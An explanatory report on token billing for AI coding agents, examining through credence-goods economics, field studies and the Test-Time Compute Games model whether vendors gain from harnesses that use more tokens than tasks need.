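# Do AI Providers Profit from Wasted Tokens? Incentives and the Design of Vendor-Built Agent Harnesses

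## Tokens, agent harnesses and the ways use is billed

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It supplies the instructions and tools, manages what text the model receives, and contains the rule for when to stop. A vendor-built harness comes from the company that sells the model. Anthropic makes Claude Code for its Claude models, and OpenAI makes Codex for its GPT models. Independent harnesses, such as OpenCode and Pi, come from people who do not sell the model.

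Model companies charge for much of this work by the token, a small unit of text, and the same job can take very different numbers of tokens. Anthropic's customer guide *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes two sessions that make the same fix to a program. In one, the agent reads a test and the file it covers, makes the edit and finishes. In the other, it searches the project and reads a dozen files before it gets to the same two. Under per-token prices, the second session earns Anthropic more, and Anthropic also wrote the software that helps determine which kind of session a customer gets. How much that matters depends on how agents run and how companies bill.

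### Tokens and their prices

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens and gives each one a number from the model's vocabulary. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000.

Input tokens are everything the model receives, and output tokens are everything it writes. An output token costs about five times as much as an input token, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. In December 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. For Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, it charged $0.10 and $0.50 on prompts of ordinary length. OpenAI's main models have the same five-to-one price ratio.

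Much of the output never reaches the customer's screen. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the computation used this way is called test-time compute. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI reports their number, withholds their text and bills them as output. A customer who caps the length of a response can pay for reasoning and receive no answer if the reasoning uses up the cap. OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models, passes on the reasoning text where it can, but some models do not return it, so the customer pays for text that only the model's provider can read.

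Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated input. The server stores its processing of the start of a prompt, and a later request can reuse it if the text matches exactly from the first token. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, requests follow a fixed order (tool descriptions, then instructions, then conversation), so changing a tool description invalidates the cache for everything after it, but adding text at the end leaves the existing cache intact. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Each reuse restarts the storage period at no extra charge. Reading the cached text costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

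### The agent loop

Agents depend on caching because they send the same text over and over. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process from inside OpenAI. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, the tool descriptions, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for an action, such as running a command. If it requests an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of actions for a single user instruction.

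Anthropic illustrates the loop with a small job, fixing one failing test. The first request contains the instructions and the user's message, and the model responds with a tool call to read the test. The second adds the test, and the model responds with a call to read the file being tested. The third adds that file, and the model sends back an edit. The fourth adds a report of the edit, and the model responds with a call to run the tests. The fifth adds the test output, and the model writes a short summary. The fix takes five requests, each containing the entire conversation up to that point.

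### What thirty turns cost

In this example, an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 on every turn after the first, where a turn is one request and its reply. The starting size is reasonable. The textbook chapter *AI Coding Harnesses and Agentic Loops* gives 5,000 to 15,000 tokens as typical for a harness's instructions, and tool descriptions can add thousands more. Anthropic's set of browser tools, for instance, takes about 6,600.

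The first request then carries 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the thirtieth 78,000. Over 30 turns the input comes to

30 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 600,000 + 870,000 = 1,470,000 tokens.

At an illustrative price of $5 per million, that is $7.35. Yet only 78,000 of those tokens are new text. The other 1,392,000 are repeats, and with caching the customer pays a tenth of the price for them and 1.25 times the price for the new text:

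78,000 × 1.25 + 1,392,000 × 0.1 = 236,700 tokens' worth at full price, or about $1.18.

| Request | Tokens sent | Read from cache | Newly stored | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.10 | $0.125 |
| 2nd | 22,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | $0.11 | $0.023 |
| 30th | 78,000 | 76,000 | 2,000 | $0.39 | $0.051 |
| All 30 | 1,470,000 | 1,392,000 | 78,000 | $7.35 | $1.18 |

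Output adds about 38 cents if the model writes 500 tokens a turn at $25 per million. At Fable 5.2's actual rates, the input would cost $11.76 without caching and about $1.06 with it. With caching, the more expensive model therefore costs slightly less than the illustrative one, because its cache reads are cheaper.

The cost of a session grows faster than its length, even with caching. Bolin notes that the total text sent during a conversation grows with the square of the conversation's length, and that cache hits bring the model's computation back to linear growth. But the customer still pays something each time the cached text is reread. In this example, sixty turns would cost $23.70 without caching and $3.16 with it, and the cached price is 2.7 times that of thirty turns. So an unnecessary turn late in a session costs more than twice as much as one near the start, and a file the agent didn't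 need to open adds a little to the cost of every later turn.

Cache lifetimes complicate this. According to Anthropic's cost documentation for Claude Code, the cache lasts an hour for subscribers. Unless they change a setting, it lasts five minutes for customers who pay by the token and for subscribers who have used up their allowance and are drawing on paid credits. For someone who works without a break, the shorter lifetime is cheaper, at $1.18 in the example against $1.48 with one-hour storage. But if they pause once for more than five minutes before the thirtieth request, the server must process all 78,000 tokens again, which raises the total to $1.62. The better default for a customer therefore depends on how often they take breaks longer than five minutes.

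### What the harness decides

imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute, describes the harness as the layer that decides what the model thinks about, which tools it can reach and when it stops. In practice the people who write a harness make a string of choices that each show up on the bill.

Vendors write the harness's opening text and choose its tools, and the customer pays for both on every turn. They also pick the default model, and Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. They set the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. Claude Code has extended reasoning on by default. Anthropic says this is because it improves results on complex planning, and that the default budget can be tens of thousands of tokens per request.

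They also decide when the agent may start subagents, which are helper agents with their own conversations. A subagent keeps bulky material out of the main conversation, which saves tokens later, but its own turns also use tokens, and it sometimes rereads files the main agent has already read. It runs on the same model as the main session unless the user specifies a cheaper one. Anthropic estimates that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan before acting, and it leaves agent teams off by default.

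When a conversation passes a set length, both Codex and Claude Code replace it with a summary, which also takes tokens to write. Claude Code also moves any command output longer than 30,000 characters into a file and shows the model only a preview. If a test program prints 400 lines of passing results, they fall below that limit and stay in the conversation for the rest of the session, unless the agent or the user asks for quieter output.

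Retries and stopping are harder to attribute to the harness alone. A harness can limit the number of turns or the attempts after an error, but the loop usually ends when the model stops calling tools, which depends on how it was trained. A lab with its own harness controls both the software and the model's training, while the maker of an independent harness has to work with however persistent or cautious the lab made the model.

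imec ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi on the same open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that the harnesses differed much more in tokens used than in tasks solved. Users can also affect how many tokens they use by changing the model or the effort level, clearing old conversations and naming the file they mean. Anthropic's guide is largely a list of such measures, which help only the people who know to take them.

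### Ways of paying, and who gets paid

Under metered billing, the customer pays a listed price for each token. This is how the labs sell direct access to their models, and how many firms pay for coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs firms around $13 per developer per active day on average, and $150 to $250 per developer per month. OpenAI's figure for Codex is $100 to $200 a month. Some products also charge for time. Anthropic's hosted agents cost 8 cents per hour of running time on top of the tokens, which is little compared with the price of the tokens themselves.

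A flat-rate plan has a fixed monthly price and a limit on use. Anthropic's plans for firms limit each member's use over a rolling five-hour window and a weekly one. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a Pro plan from $100 a month with five or twenty times the limits of the cheaper Plus plan. The subscriber sees no price per token, but the same requests run in the background and use up the allowance. An extra turn therefore reduces how much more work the subscriber can do that week and uses the seller's computing time, but brings the seller no direct revenue.

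That changes when a customer reaches the plan's limit. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes the usual sequence, in which the customer uses up what the plan includes and then continues on credits bought separately. For agents, prepaid credits are mostly metered billing, with a rate for converting tokens into credits. A million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex cost 200 credits as input, 10 as cached input and 1,000 as output. GitHub (2026) moved its coding assistant Copilot to credits in June 2026, and a $10 monthly plan now includes $10 worth of use at listed token prices. Before that, a short question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same.

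OpenAI's rate card prices GPT-6 Sol by the message in ChatGPT and by the token in Codex. A ChatGPT message costs a business customer 10 credits whether the user selects medium, high or extra high reasoning. In Codex, the model costs 250 credits per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. If the model reasons for longer, OpenAI bears the added cost in ChatGPT, while the customer bears it in Codex.

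Some vendors charge per result, regardless of how many tokens the agent uses. Intercom charges $0.99 when its customer-service agent Fin resolves a conversation, however many steps the agent takes. Sierra, which sells similar agents, argues that charging per result aligns its success with the customer's. This removes the reward for extra tokens, since the seller now pays for them, but the seller and customer may disagree about what counts as a result. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved when the person confirms that the answer helped, and also when the person leaves without asking for more, though some of those people will have given up. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, also asks who decides whether a result was good enough to pay for.

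The company that collects the money is not always the one that trained the model. A lab can sell its models directly, by the token or by subscription, and supply the harness too. Resellers also sell access to labs' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do so through their cloud services and bill customers themselves, while GitHub does so through its own harness. With an independent harness, the user pays a lab or a reseller for the tokens, and the harness's maker earns nothing from that sale. Even a vendor-built harness does not always bring its vendor token revenue. Users can connect Codex to any compatible service, and someone who runs it on a downloaded model buys no tokens from OpenAI.

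### What serving the user means

An agent serves the user when it gets the task done using no more money, allowance and waiting time than the user would accept if they knew roughly how much the agent used and what a setting that used less would have achieved. Few users know this about any particular task.

An agent that costs less per attempt can cost more per solved task, which is total spending divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. Suppose one agent costs $1.00 per attempt and completes half its tasks, while another costs $1.50 and completes nine in ten. The first costs $2.00 per solved task and the second $1.67, so a user who knew this would normally choose the second, even though it uses more tokens. The invoice would look the same if the extra $0.50 per attempt did not improve the results.

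When a firm pays by the token, "the user" may also be two parties, the developer who types the requests and the firm that receives the bill. A developer with no budget to watch can reasonably leave the strongest model on high effort all day. Whoever approves the invoice may see it differently, which is why Anthropic and GitHub both give administrators spending caps. A default can suit the developer but cost the employer too much, so a developer's satisfaction is weak evidence that the firm got its money's worth.

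Arguments about vendor-built harnesses tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

1. An incentive exists: the seller earns more when the agent uses more tokens than the task needs. Prices and contract terms largely settle this, and the answer can differ between two customers of the same company.
2. Products follow the incentive: vendor-built harnesses use more tokens than the work requires, and they do so because of how their makers get paid. Showing it takes measurements, and a comparison with harnesses whose makers have nothing to gain.
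3. This is intended: people at the company chose a wasteful design in order to sell more tokens. Token counts cannot show that, because accidents leave the same trace. Bolin recounts a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the cache and made requests more expensive to process, with no sign that anyone wanted it.
4. Users lose: they pay for tokens that an informed user would have refused. They can lose through a plain bug in an independent harness, whose maker gains nothing by it. They can also come out ahead on tokens that a company was glad to sell them, if those tokens finish enough extra tasks.

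## What economic theory predicts when the seller decides how much is used

Fred Benenson made an early version of the incentive argument in *Perverse incentives of vibe coding* (2025), an essay on building software by describing it to an AI and accepting most of what it writes. He argued that coding assistants tend to write more code than a job needs, and that companies that charge by the token have little reason to make them more concise. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), by Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, presents a similar argument mathematically and concludes that providers who charge for computation can gain by using more of it even when it barely improves the answer.

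The argument has four premises: the customer pays for each token, each token sells for more than it costs to produce, the seller decides through the harness or the model how many tokens a task takes, and the customer can't tell how many the task needed. If all four hold, a seller that adds x unneeded tokens, each with price p and cost c, earns an extra x(p − c), and the customer can't detect the waste.

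### Credence goods

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term credence goods for services where the buyer has to take the seller's word for how much they need. For example, a mechanic who tells a driver that the brakes need replacing also earns money by replacing them. Afterwards the driver knows that the car stops, but not whether the old brakes needed replacing.

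*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates Darby and Karni's argument that suppliers, even competitive ones, will keep prescribing more than is necessary in markets with two features. The buyer lacks the expertise to judge what the job requires, and it is cheaper for one supplier to diagnose and fix the problem than to split the work between two. The market for coding agents has both features. An agent diagnoses the problem by reading the files it will later edit, so a second opinion from another agent means paying for much of that reading again. When the agent finishes, the user can see that the tests pass, but can't easily see whether it needed to open a dozen files to get there.

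*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways a seller can exploit this. Overtreatment is doing more than the job needs, such as replacing an engine that only needed adjusting. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging is billing for work the seller never did. For an agent, overtreatment would mean unnecessary turns or reasoning, and undertreatment would mean stopping too soon or using too weak a model. Overcharging would mean billing for tokens the model never produced.

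Which of these is profitable depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer can't observe the repair but pays only if the car runs. If a small repair is enough, a dishonest garage would do that and bill for a large one, because actually doing the large one would cost more and bring in the same money. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do, but it can still do a large repair that the car didn't need. The files an agent opened and the commands it ran are like parts the customer can inspect. Hidden reasoning is more like the unobserved repair, and inventing reasoning tokens would be cheaper for a dishonest seller than generating them.

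### Why a percentage margin favours the bigger job

The model in Dulleck and Kerschbamer has a cheap treatment that fixes only minor problems and an expensive one that fixes both minor and major problems. Customers know how likely they are to have a major problem, but only the seller finds out whether they do. Suppose customers can verify which treatment they got, but can't hold the seller liable if it fails. The seller then gives everyone the treatment with the larger markup, which is the price minus the seller's cost. The markups must be equal for the seller to have nothing to gain from a false diagnosis.

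For example, suppose a small job costs the seller $1 and a large job $4, and three customers in ten need the large one. A seller that adds 25% to its costs charges $1.25 and $5.00, so it makes 25 cents on a small job and $1.00 on a large one. It will recommend the large job to everybody. Seven customers in ten then get an extra $3 of work that does nothing for them, an average waste of $2.10 per customer. If the seller charged $1.50 and $4.50 instead, it would make 50 cents on either job and gain nothing by recommending the wrong one.

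Per-token prices resemble the first price list. If each token sells for more than it costs to produce, profit grows with the number of tokens, so large jobs carry a larger markup than small ones. A seller could equalise the markups by charging a fixed fee per task and selling the tokens at cost.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that markets can arrive at equal markups on their own. Customers who understand the price list can tell which treatment the seller prefers to sell, so a seller with unequal markups loses business or has to accept a lower price. But the result holds only if customers are alike, stay with a seller after its diagnosis, and can either verify the treatment or hold the seller liable if it fails. Without liability, customers also have to know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Customers of AI labs know list prices, but not what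 a token costs to produce.

Chiu and Karni reached a different conclusion with a model closer to token billing. Two repair shops charge the same posted price per hour, and each decides how many hours to prescribe. Customers can seek a second opinion, at a cost that varies from customer to customer and that only the customer knows. Chiu and Karni proved that such a market has no equilibrium without fraud. The two results differ largely because of how the sellers charge. An hourly price, like a token price, rewards longer jobs, and sellers in this model can't switch to prices that don't.

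An old remedy is to separate the person who advises from the person who sells. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies, so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. An independent harness partly separates these roles, since its maker doesn't sell the tokens, but the lab's training still affects how many the model uses.

### Evidence from taxis and medicine

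None of this shows that sellers actually take advantage. Taxi rides are a good test because a satellite tracker can measure a detour exactly and the driver can hardly mistake the passenger's destination. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) sent three men on 174 rides in Athens. The men left the same taxi stand for the same destination, on average 83 seconds apart. One gave the address in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but said he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. They swapped roles between routes.

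Detours were profitable because drivers kept the whole fare. The researchers estimated that a minute spent on a detour earned 37 euro cents after fuel, compared with 16 cents for a minute stuck in traffic. Rides were 5% longer than the shortest possible route for the apparent local and 10% longer for the two passengers who said they were strangers, and the longer routes didn't save time. Overcharging, by contrast, mainly affected the English speaker. Drivers used the night rate by day or invented surcharges on 19% of that passenger's rides, but on only 5% and 9% of the Greek speakers' rides. A Greek from out of town would probably know the tariff, because it is the same all over Greece.

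The published study (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) confirmed both patterns and found that passengers who didn't know the tariff were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that the sample had by then grown to 348 rides and that most of the drivers were honest.

Drivers also reacted to who was paying. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013) covers 256 further rides in which every passenger claimed to be new to the city and asked for a receipt. Half also said their employer would reimburse them. Those who mentioned reimbursement were about 13% more likely to pay too much for the distance driven, but their drivers took no more detours than the other drivers, possibly because a detour takes up the passenger's time whoever pays the fare.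 Developers whose employers pay for tokens are in a similar position, and may notice a slow agent sooner than an expensive one.

The incentive to run up usage is probably weaker for a harness vendor than for a taxi driver. A driver can judge each passenger separately and keeps the money from a detour. A harness has the same defaults for many customers, including some who track their token use closely, and the engineers who choose those defaults are paid salaries. Balafoutas and colleagues similarly note that mechanics and doctors on fixed wages have less direct reason to cheat.

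Medicine is a better guide to the effect of billing itself, because different doctors do the same work under different forms of payment. Fee-for-service pays a doctor for each service, while capitation pays a fixed sum per patient, however much treatment the patient receives. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked medical students to act as doctors and choose how many services to provide, with real patients receiving money based on their choices. The students provided too many services under fee-for-service and too few under capitation, although they also gave considerable weight to the patients' benefit.

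In a similar experiment with 213 participants, Brosig-Koch and Hennig-Schmidt (2015) found that both errors were smaller than if participants had cared only about profit. A mix of the two payment systems brought treatment closer to what was best for the patient. In the experiment reported in *Custom-made healthcare*, each participant treated patients under both systems, and gave a fee-for-service patient considerably more care than a capitation patient with the same illness. For evidence from real medicine, Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

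### Test-Time Compute Games

Artola Velasco and colleagues model the AI market directly. Several providers compete to do the same kind of task, and each chooses a level of test-time compute, written θ. A higher θ can mean longer reasoning or more attempts at an answer. Each provider's answers have a quality q(θ), measured in dollars of benefit to the user. The provider charges p(θ) and spends c(θ). Then

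user's value: V(θ) = q(θ) − p(θ)

provider's profit: U(θ) = s × (p(θ) − c(θ)),

where s is the share of users who choose that provider. When one provider serves everyone, the total value to both sides is q(θ) − c(θ), because the price only moves money from one to the other. The authors assume that quality never falls as compute rises, and that the margin p(θ) − c(θ) always grows.

In the basic version, users always pick the provider that offers them the most value. Call the best offer that the strongest provider's closest rival could make V₂*. In equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its compute alone, the strongest provider serves everyone and sets its compute at

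θ₁ = the largest θ for which V₁(θ) > V₂*.

The leading provider keeps adding compute until one more step would lose it the users. At least one rival earns nothing but offers enough to take those users if the leader added more.

The paper's introductory example has two providers, each with a low and a high setting. Both providers charge 25% above cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

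| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Worth to user | Cost | Price | User's value | Profit if chosen | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

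Provider 1 beats anything Provider 2 can offer at either setting, so it chooses the high one, which earns it four times as much profit as the low one. The extra compute costs 75 cents to produce and gives the user 40 cents' worth of accuracy, but the user pays about 94 cents for it. The user loses about 54 cents, the provider gains about 19, and total value falls from $1.15 to $0.80. The ratio of the best achievable total to the equilibrium total, which economists call the price of anarchy, is 1.15 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.44.

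This user knows exactly what each provider offers and picks the better one, but still loses because they can't choose the setting. Control over quantity and a weak rival are therefore enough to create the incentive, even when the buyer is well informed. If Provider 1 let the user pick the setting, a user who knew these figures would choose the low one. Stronger competition could have the same effect. If Provider 2's best offer were worth 60 cents instead of 37.5, Provider 1 would lose the user at the high setting and would have to return to the low one.

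To estimate the loss with real models, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated two kinds of market. The first had nine instruct models, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, from the Llama and Qwen families. The second had three small reasoning models distilled from (trained to imitate) the larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from four benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and, for the instruct models only, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). An instruct model could generate 1 to 64 answers to a question and submit either the most common one or the one that a scoring model rated highest. For the reasoning models, the researchers generated 32 answers per question, sorted them by length into five groups and treated each group as a level of compute.

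They took token prices from public listings, typically around 10 cents per million, and assumed that every provider charged 25% more than its costs. They also had to assume a value for accuracy, which they set at 0.8 to 5 cents per percentage point, depending on the benchmark.

The main results are for school mathematics. As compute increased, users at first gained from better answers, then lost as the price rose by more than the improvement was worth to them. Providers used more compute than was best for users. Among the instruct models, the best achievable total value was 1.19 times the equilibrium total, which the authors describe as up to 19% inefficiency. This means the market lost 16% of the value it could have produced. Among the reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6%. Agents run on reasoning models, so the smaller figure is arguably more relevant, though the simulation gave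 those providers much less room to vary their compute.

### The proposed auction

As a remedy, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose that providers bid for each task. The user sends a platform some sample questions, and each provider bids a quality and a price. The platform picks the bid with the highest value, meaning quality minus price. Whatever price the winner bid, the user pays the quality the winner delivers minus the value of the second-best bid, and so gets exactly the value the runner-up offered. A provider can then do no better than to choose the compute level that maximises quality minus cost, and bid its true cost.

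In the two-provider example, Provider 1 would bid its low setting at $0.25, for a value of $1.15. Provider 2 would bid its low setting at $0.50, for a value of $0.50. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Total value returns to $1.15, but the user gets $0.50, which is $0.05 less than in the wasteful market, while the provider's profit rises from $0.25 to $0.65. The auction removes the waste but doesn't guarantee the user any of the savings, because the user's share depends on how good the second-best provider is.

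Users did gain in the simulations with closer rivals. In the instruct market, the auction winner generated 2 answers per question instead of the market's 16, the price fell from $1.20 to $0.32 per thousand questions, and the value to users rose by 29%. In the reasoning market, the value to users rose by 2.8%, while the compute level stayed the same and the price went up. There was no excess compute to remove in that market, so the gain came from sending every question to the better provider.

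An auction like this needs a reliable score for quality. The authors consider coding suitable because software can check much of the work automatically. But a developer's next request may look nothing like the samples, and providers could collude on their bids. The authors have tested the auction only in simulation.

### How well the assumptions fit agents

The growing margin is the most important assumption, and the authors chose the 25% used in the simulations rather than measuring it. Per-token billing produces a growing margin only if the tokens sell above cost. Most of an agent's input is cached text, which sells at a steep discount. If a lab sold cached text at or below cost, a long session with much rereading would earn the lab less than the token count suggests. Profitable waste is more likely in output and reasoning tokens, which sell for far more.

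Users of agents also know less than users in the basic model. Artola Velasco and colleagues have a second version in which users sometimes choose a worse provider, and a parameter β measures how strongly value affects their choice. For small changes, their profit formula implies that a provider gains from extra compute as long as

percentage gain in margin (as a fraction) > β × (1 − s) × dollars of value the user loses.

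Padding is therefore more profitable when users are poorly informed, which makes β small, and when the provider already has a large market share s. A provider with 80% of the market has only 20% of users left to win from competitors, compared with 90% for a provider with a 10% share.

The models in the simulations also differed greatly from current agents. The largest had 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and all of them answered single questions. An agent can use extra tokens to run tests and correct its own mistakes, so its work may keep improving long after more attempts at a school mathematics problem would have stopped helping. Sorting a reasoning model's answers by length is also a weak substitute for telling it to reason longer, since an answer may be long because the model got stuck. The size of the loss in these simulations is therefore weak evidence about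 coding agents. The argument about direction applies better to them, but only for customers who pay by the token.

### Flat-rate plans

Under a flat-rate plan, the customer pays the same price however many tokens are used, so each token reduces the provider's margin. The provider therefore prefers to use the least compute that will keep the customer.

Suppose the same two providers serve a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 5 cents. Provider 1's extra accuracy is worth $1.00 to this user and costs 75 cents to produce, so the high setting is better overall. Under metered billing, Provider 1 chooses it and everyone gains. Suppose instead that Provider 1 sells a subscription that works out at $1.25 per task. The high setting gives the user a net benefit of $3.25 and the provider a profit of 25 cents, while the low setting gives them $2.25 and $1.00. Provider 2, still charging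 its old prices, can offer the user at most about $1.88, so Provider 1 saves on computing by choosing the low setting and still keeps the user. The user loses $1.00 compared with the high setting, and total value falls from $3.50 to $3.25.

This matches what the medical students did under capitation. For a subscriber to a coding agent, underprovision would mean a lower default effort, a weaker model or an agent that stops early. It would be as hard for the subscriber to prove as waste would be for a metered customer.

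Usage limits complicate the prediction, because what an unneeded token does for the seller depends on what the subscriber does at the limit.

- A subscriber who never reaches the limit costs the seller more with every wasted token.
- A subscriber who uses the whole allowance and then stops uses the same number of tokens with or without waste. The seller's costs don't change, but the subscriber gets less done and may either move to a bigger plan or cancel.
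- A subscriber who buys credits after reaching the limit pays for the waste. Each wasted token in the allowance pushes a useful one into the credits, so the seller gains almost as it would under metered billing.

The same harness and defaults can serve all three kinds of subscriber as well as customers who pay by the token. A change that saves tokens may therefore cost the lab money on some accounts and save it money on others, so the lab's overall incentive depends on the mix of accounts.

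### Full and idle servers

A taxi driver with passengers waiting has less reason to take a detour, because the next passenger pays a new fixed fee. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a detour loses the driver a lot of other business at peak times but almost none when the streets are quiet. Athens had about 350 taxis per 100,000 people, compared with 280 in London. According to Balafoutas and colleagues, drivers in Athens typically waited a long time for their next fare, which made detours much more profitable than short trips.

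The same reasoning applies to a lab's servers. Suppose a million tokens sell for $5 and cost $1 to run. If some servers are idle, a million wasted tokens on a metered account earn the lab $4. If all the servers are busy, those tokens displace a million that another customer would have bought for the same $5, and the lab gains nothing. On a flat-rate account, the waste costs the lab $1 when servers are idle and $5 in lost sales when they are full. A lab short of computing power should therefore want an efficient harness, especially for subscribers.

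Sellers can still profit from fraud when they have more demand than they can serve. Darby and Karni also considered this case, in which the profitable fraud is charging for work that was never done, because it takes up no capacity. A shortage can also end when a lab builds more data centres. In Chiu and Karni's model, the amount of fraud rises and falls with the length of the suppliers' queues, which suggests that the incentive in a real market would also vary over time.

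### Competition and repeat custom

If a seller pads every metered task by 10% without improving the result, its profit per customer also rises by 10%, so padding is profitable unless it drives away more than one customer in eleven. Padding of this size would be hard to detect from a few bills, because two unpadded attempts at the same task can easily differ by more than 10% in token use. But developers who use an agent every day have many chances to notice, and a firm can try two products on similar work.

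Competition seems to help in other credence markets. Rasch and Waibel studied garages in Germany and found that stronger competition lowered their incentive to overcharge. The evidence that repeat business helps is weaker. Balafoutas and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment on car repairs, by Schneider, in which concern for reputation made no difference to the service.

In *Test-Time Compute Games*, the amount of padding depends on how much more value the best provider offers than the next best. If two labs offer nearly the same value, neither can waste much compute without losing the user. If one lab is far ahead, it can add unneeded compute until most of its advantage is gone and still be the best choice. Its customers are right to stay even though they pay for waste, so their staying is poor evidence that there is none.

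### Predictions by form of billing

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's work on liability applies to payment per result. They showed that a seller who charges one fixed price, and is liable if the treatment fails, will provide the cheapest treatment that works. Liability is the weak point, because patients, doctors and courts may disagree about whether a treatment succeeded. In *Physician Performance Pay*, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues added a bonus for reaching a set quality of care, and participants came closer to the right amount of treatment under both fee-for-service and capitation.

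The predictions below are for a seller that cares only about profit, which exaggerates how most taxi drivers and medical students behaved.

| Form of billing | Effect of an unneeded token on the seller | Predicted tendency | Main limit on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, idle servers | Earns the price minus a small running cost | Too many tokens | Customers who notice and can switch |
| Metered, full servers | Takes the place of a token another customer would buy | Little reason to pad | Ends when the lab adds capacity |
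| Flat rate, customer stays below the limit | Adds cost and no revenue | Too few tokens | Cancellations over poor results |
| Flat rate, customer stops at the limit | Leaves total use unchanged | Weak incentive either way | Cancellations, offset by upgrades to bigger plans |
| Flat rate, then credits | Pushes useful work into paid credits | Too many tokens | Customers who watch their allowance |
| Fixed price per message | Adds cost and no revenue | Too little work per message, and more follow-up messages | Customers who switch to a better answer |
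| Price per result | Adds cost and no revenue | The cheapest attempt that counts as a result | How the contract defines a result |
| Metered model in an independent harness | Earns money for the lab, none for the harness maker | No reason for the harness to pad, though the lab may still train the model to use more | Ability to switch to another lab's model |

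## Tests of whether token bills can be inflated unnoticed

A seller can inflate a token bill by reporting more tokens than the model generated, or by making the model generate more tokens than the answer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms for these are overcharging and overtreatment. Overcharging takes almost no computing but makes the invoice false, while overtreatment uses computing time and leaves the invoice accurate. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small models they ran themselves, and have also audited companies that resell access to the labs' models.

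### One text, several token counts

A customer who receives a text can't tell how many tokens the model used to write it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", or as four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way but pays twice as much for four tokens as for two.

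The paper comes from the group behind *Test-Time Compute Games* and also treats the incentive mathematically. If the model generates n tokens at a cost of c each, and the provider reports m tokens at a price of r each, the provider's profit is

m × r − n × c.

An extra token that is billed but never generated adds its full price, r, to the provider's profit, while one that the model generates adds only r − c, where c is the cost of generating it.

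Competition on price can strengthen this incentive. A provider that reports 25% more tokens than it generated can advertise a per-token price 20% below its rival's and still collect the same amount per answer. Customers who compare price lists would pick the dishonest provider.

Customers would have better grounds for a complaint if providers had to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token. Many services let a model choose its next token only from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities together reach a set level. The model couldn't have produced a reported token from outside that group. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the highest token count that would pass a check for such tokens is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

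However, a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest count. The researchers tested a simpler method on answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, they could overcharge by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, by 1.8% when it was 0.95 and by 0.28% when it was 0.9. These figures are for a setting that makes the model's word choice unusually random, which suits creative writing better than code. Disclosure would therefore leave little room for this kind of overcharging in most coding work. But labs have a reason to keep the probabilities private, since competitors could learn from them.

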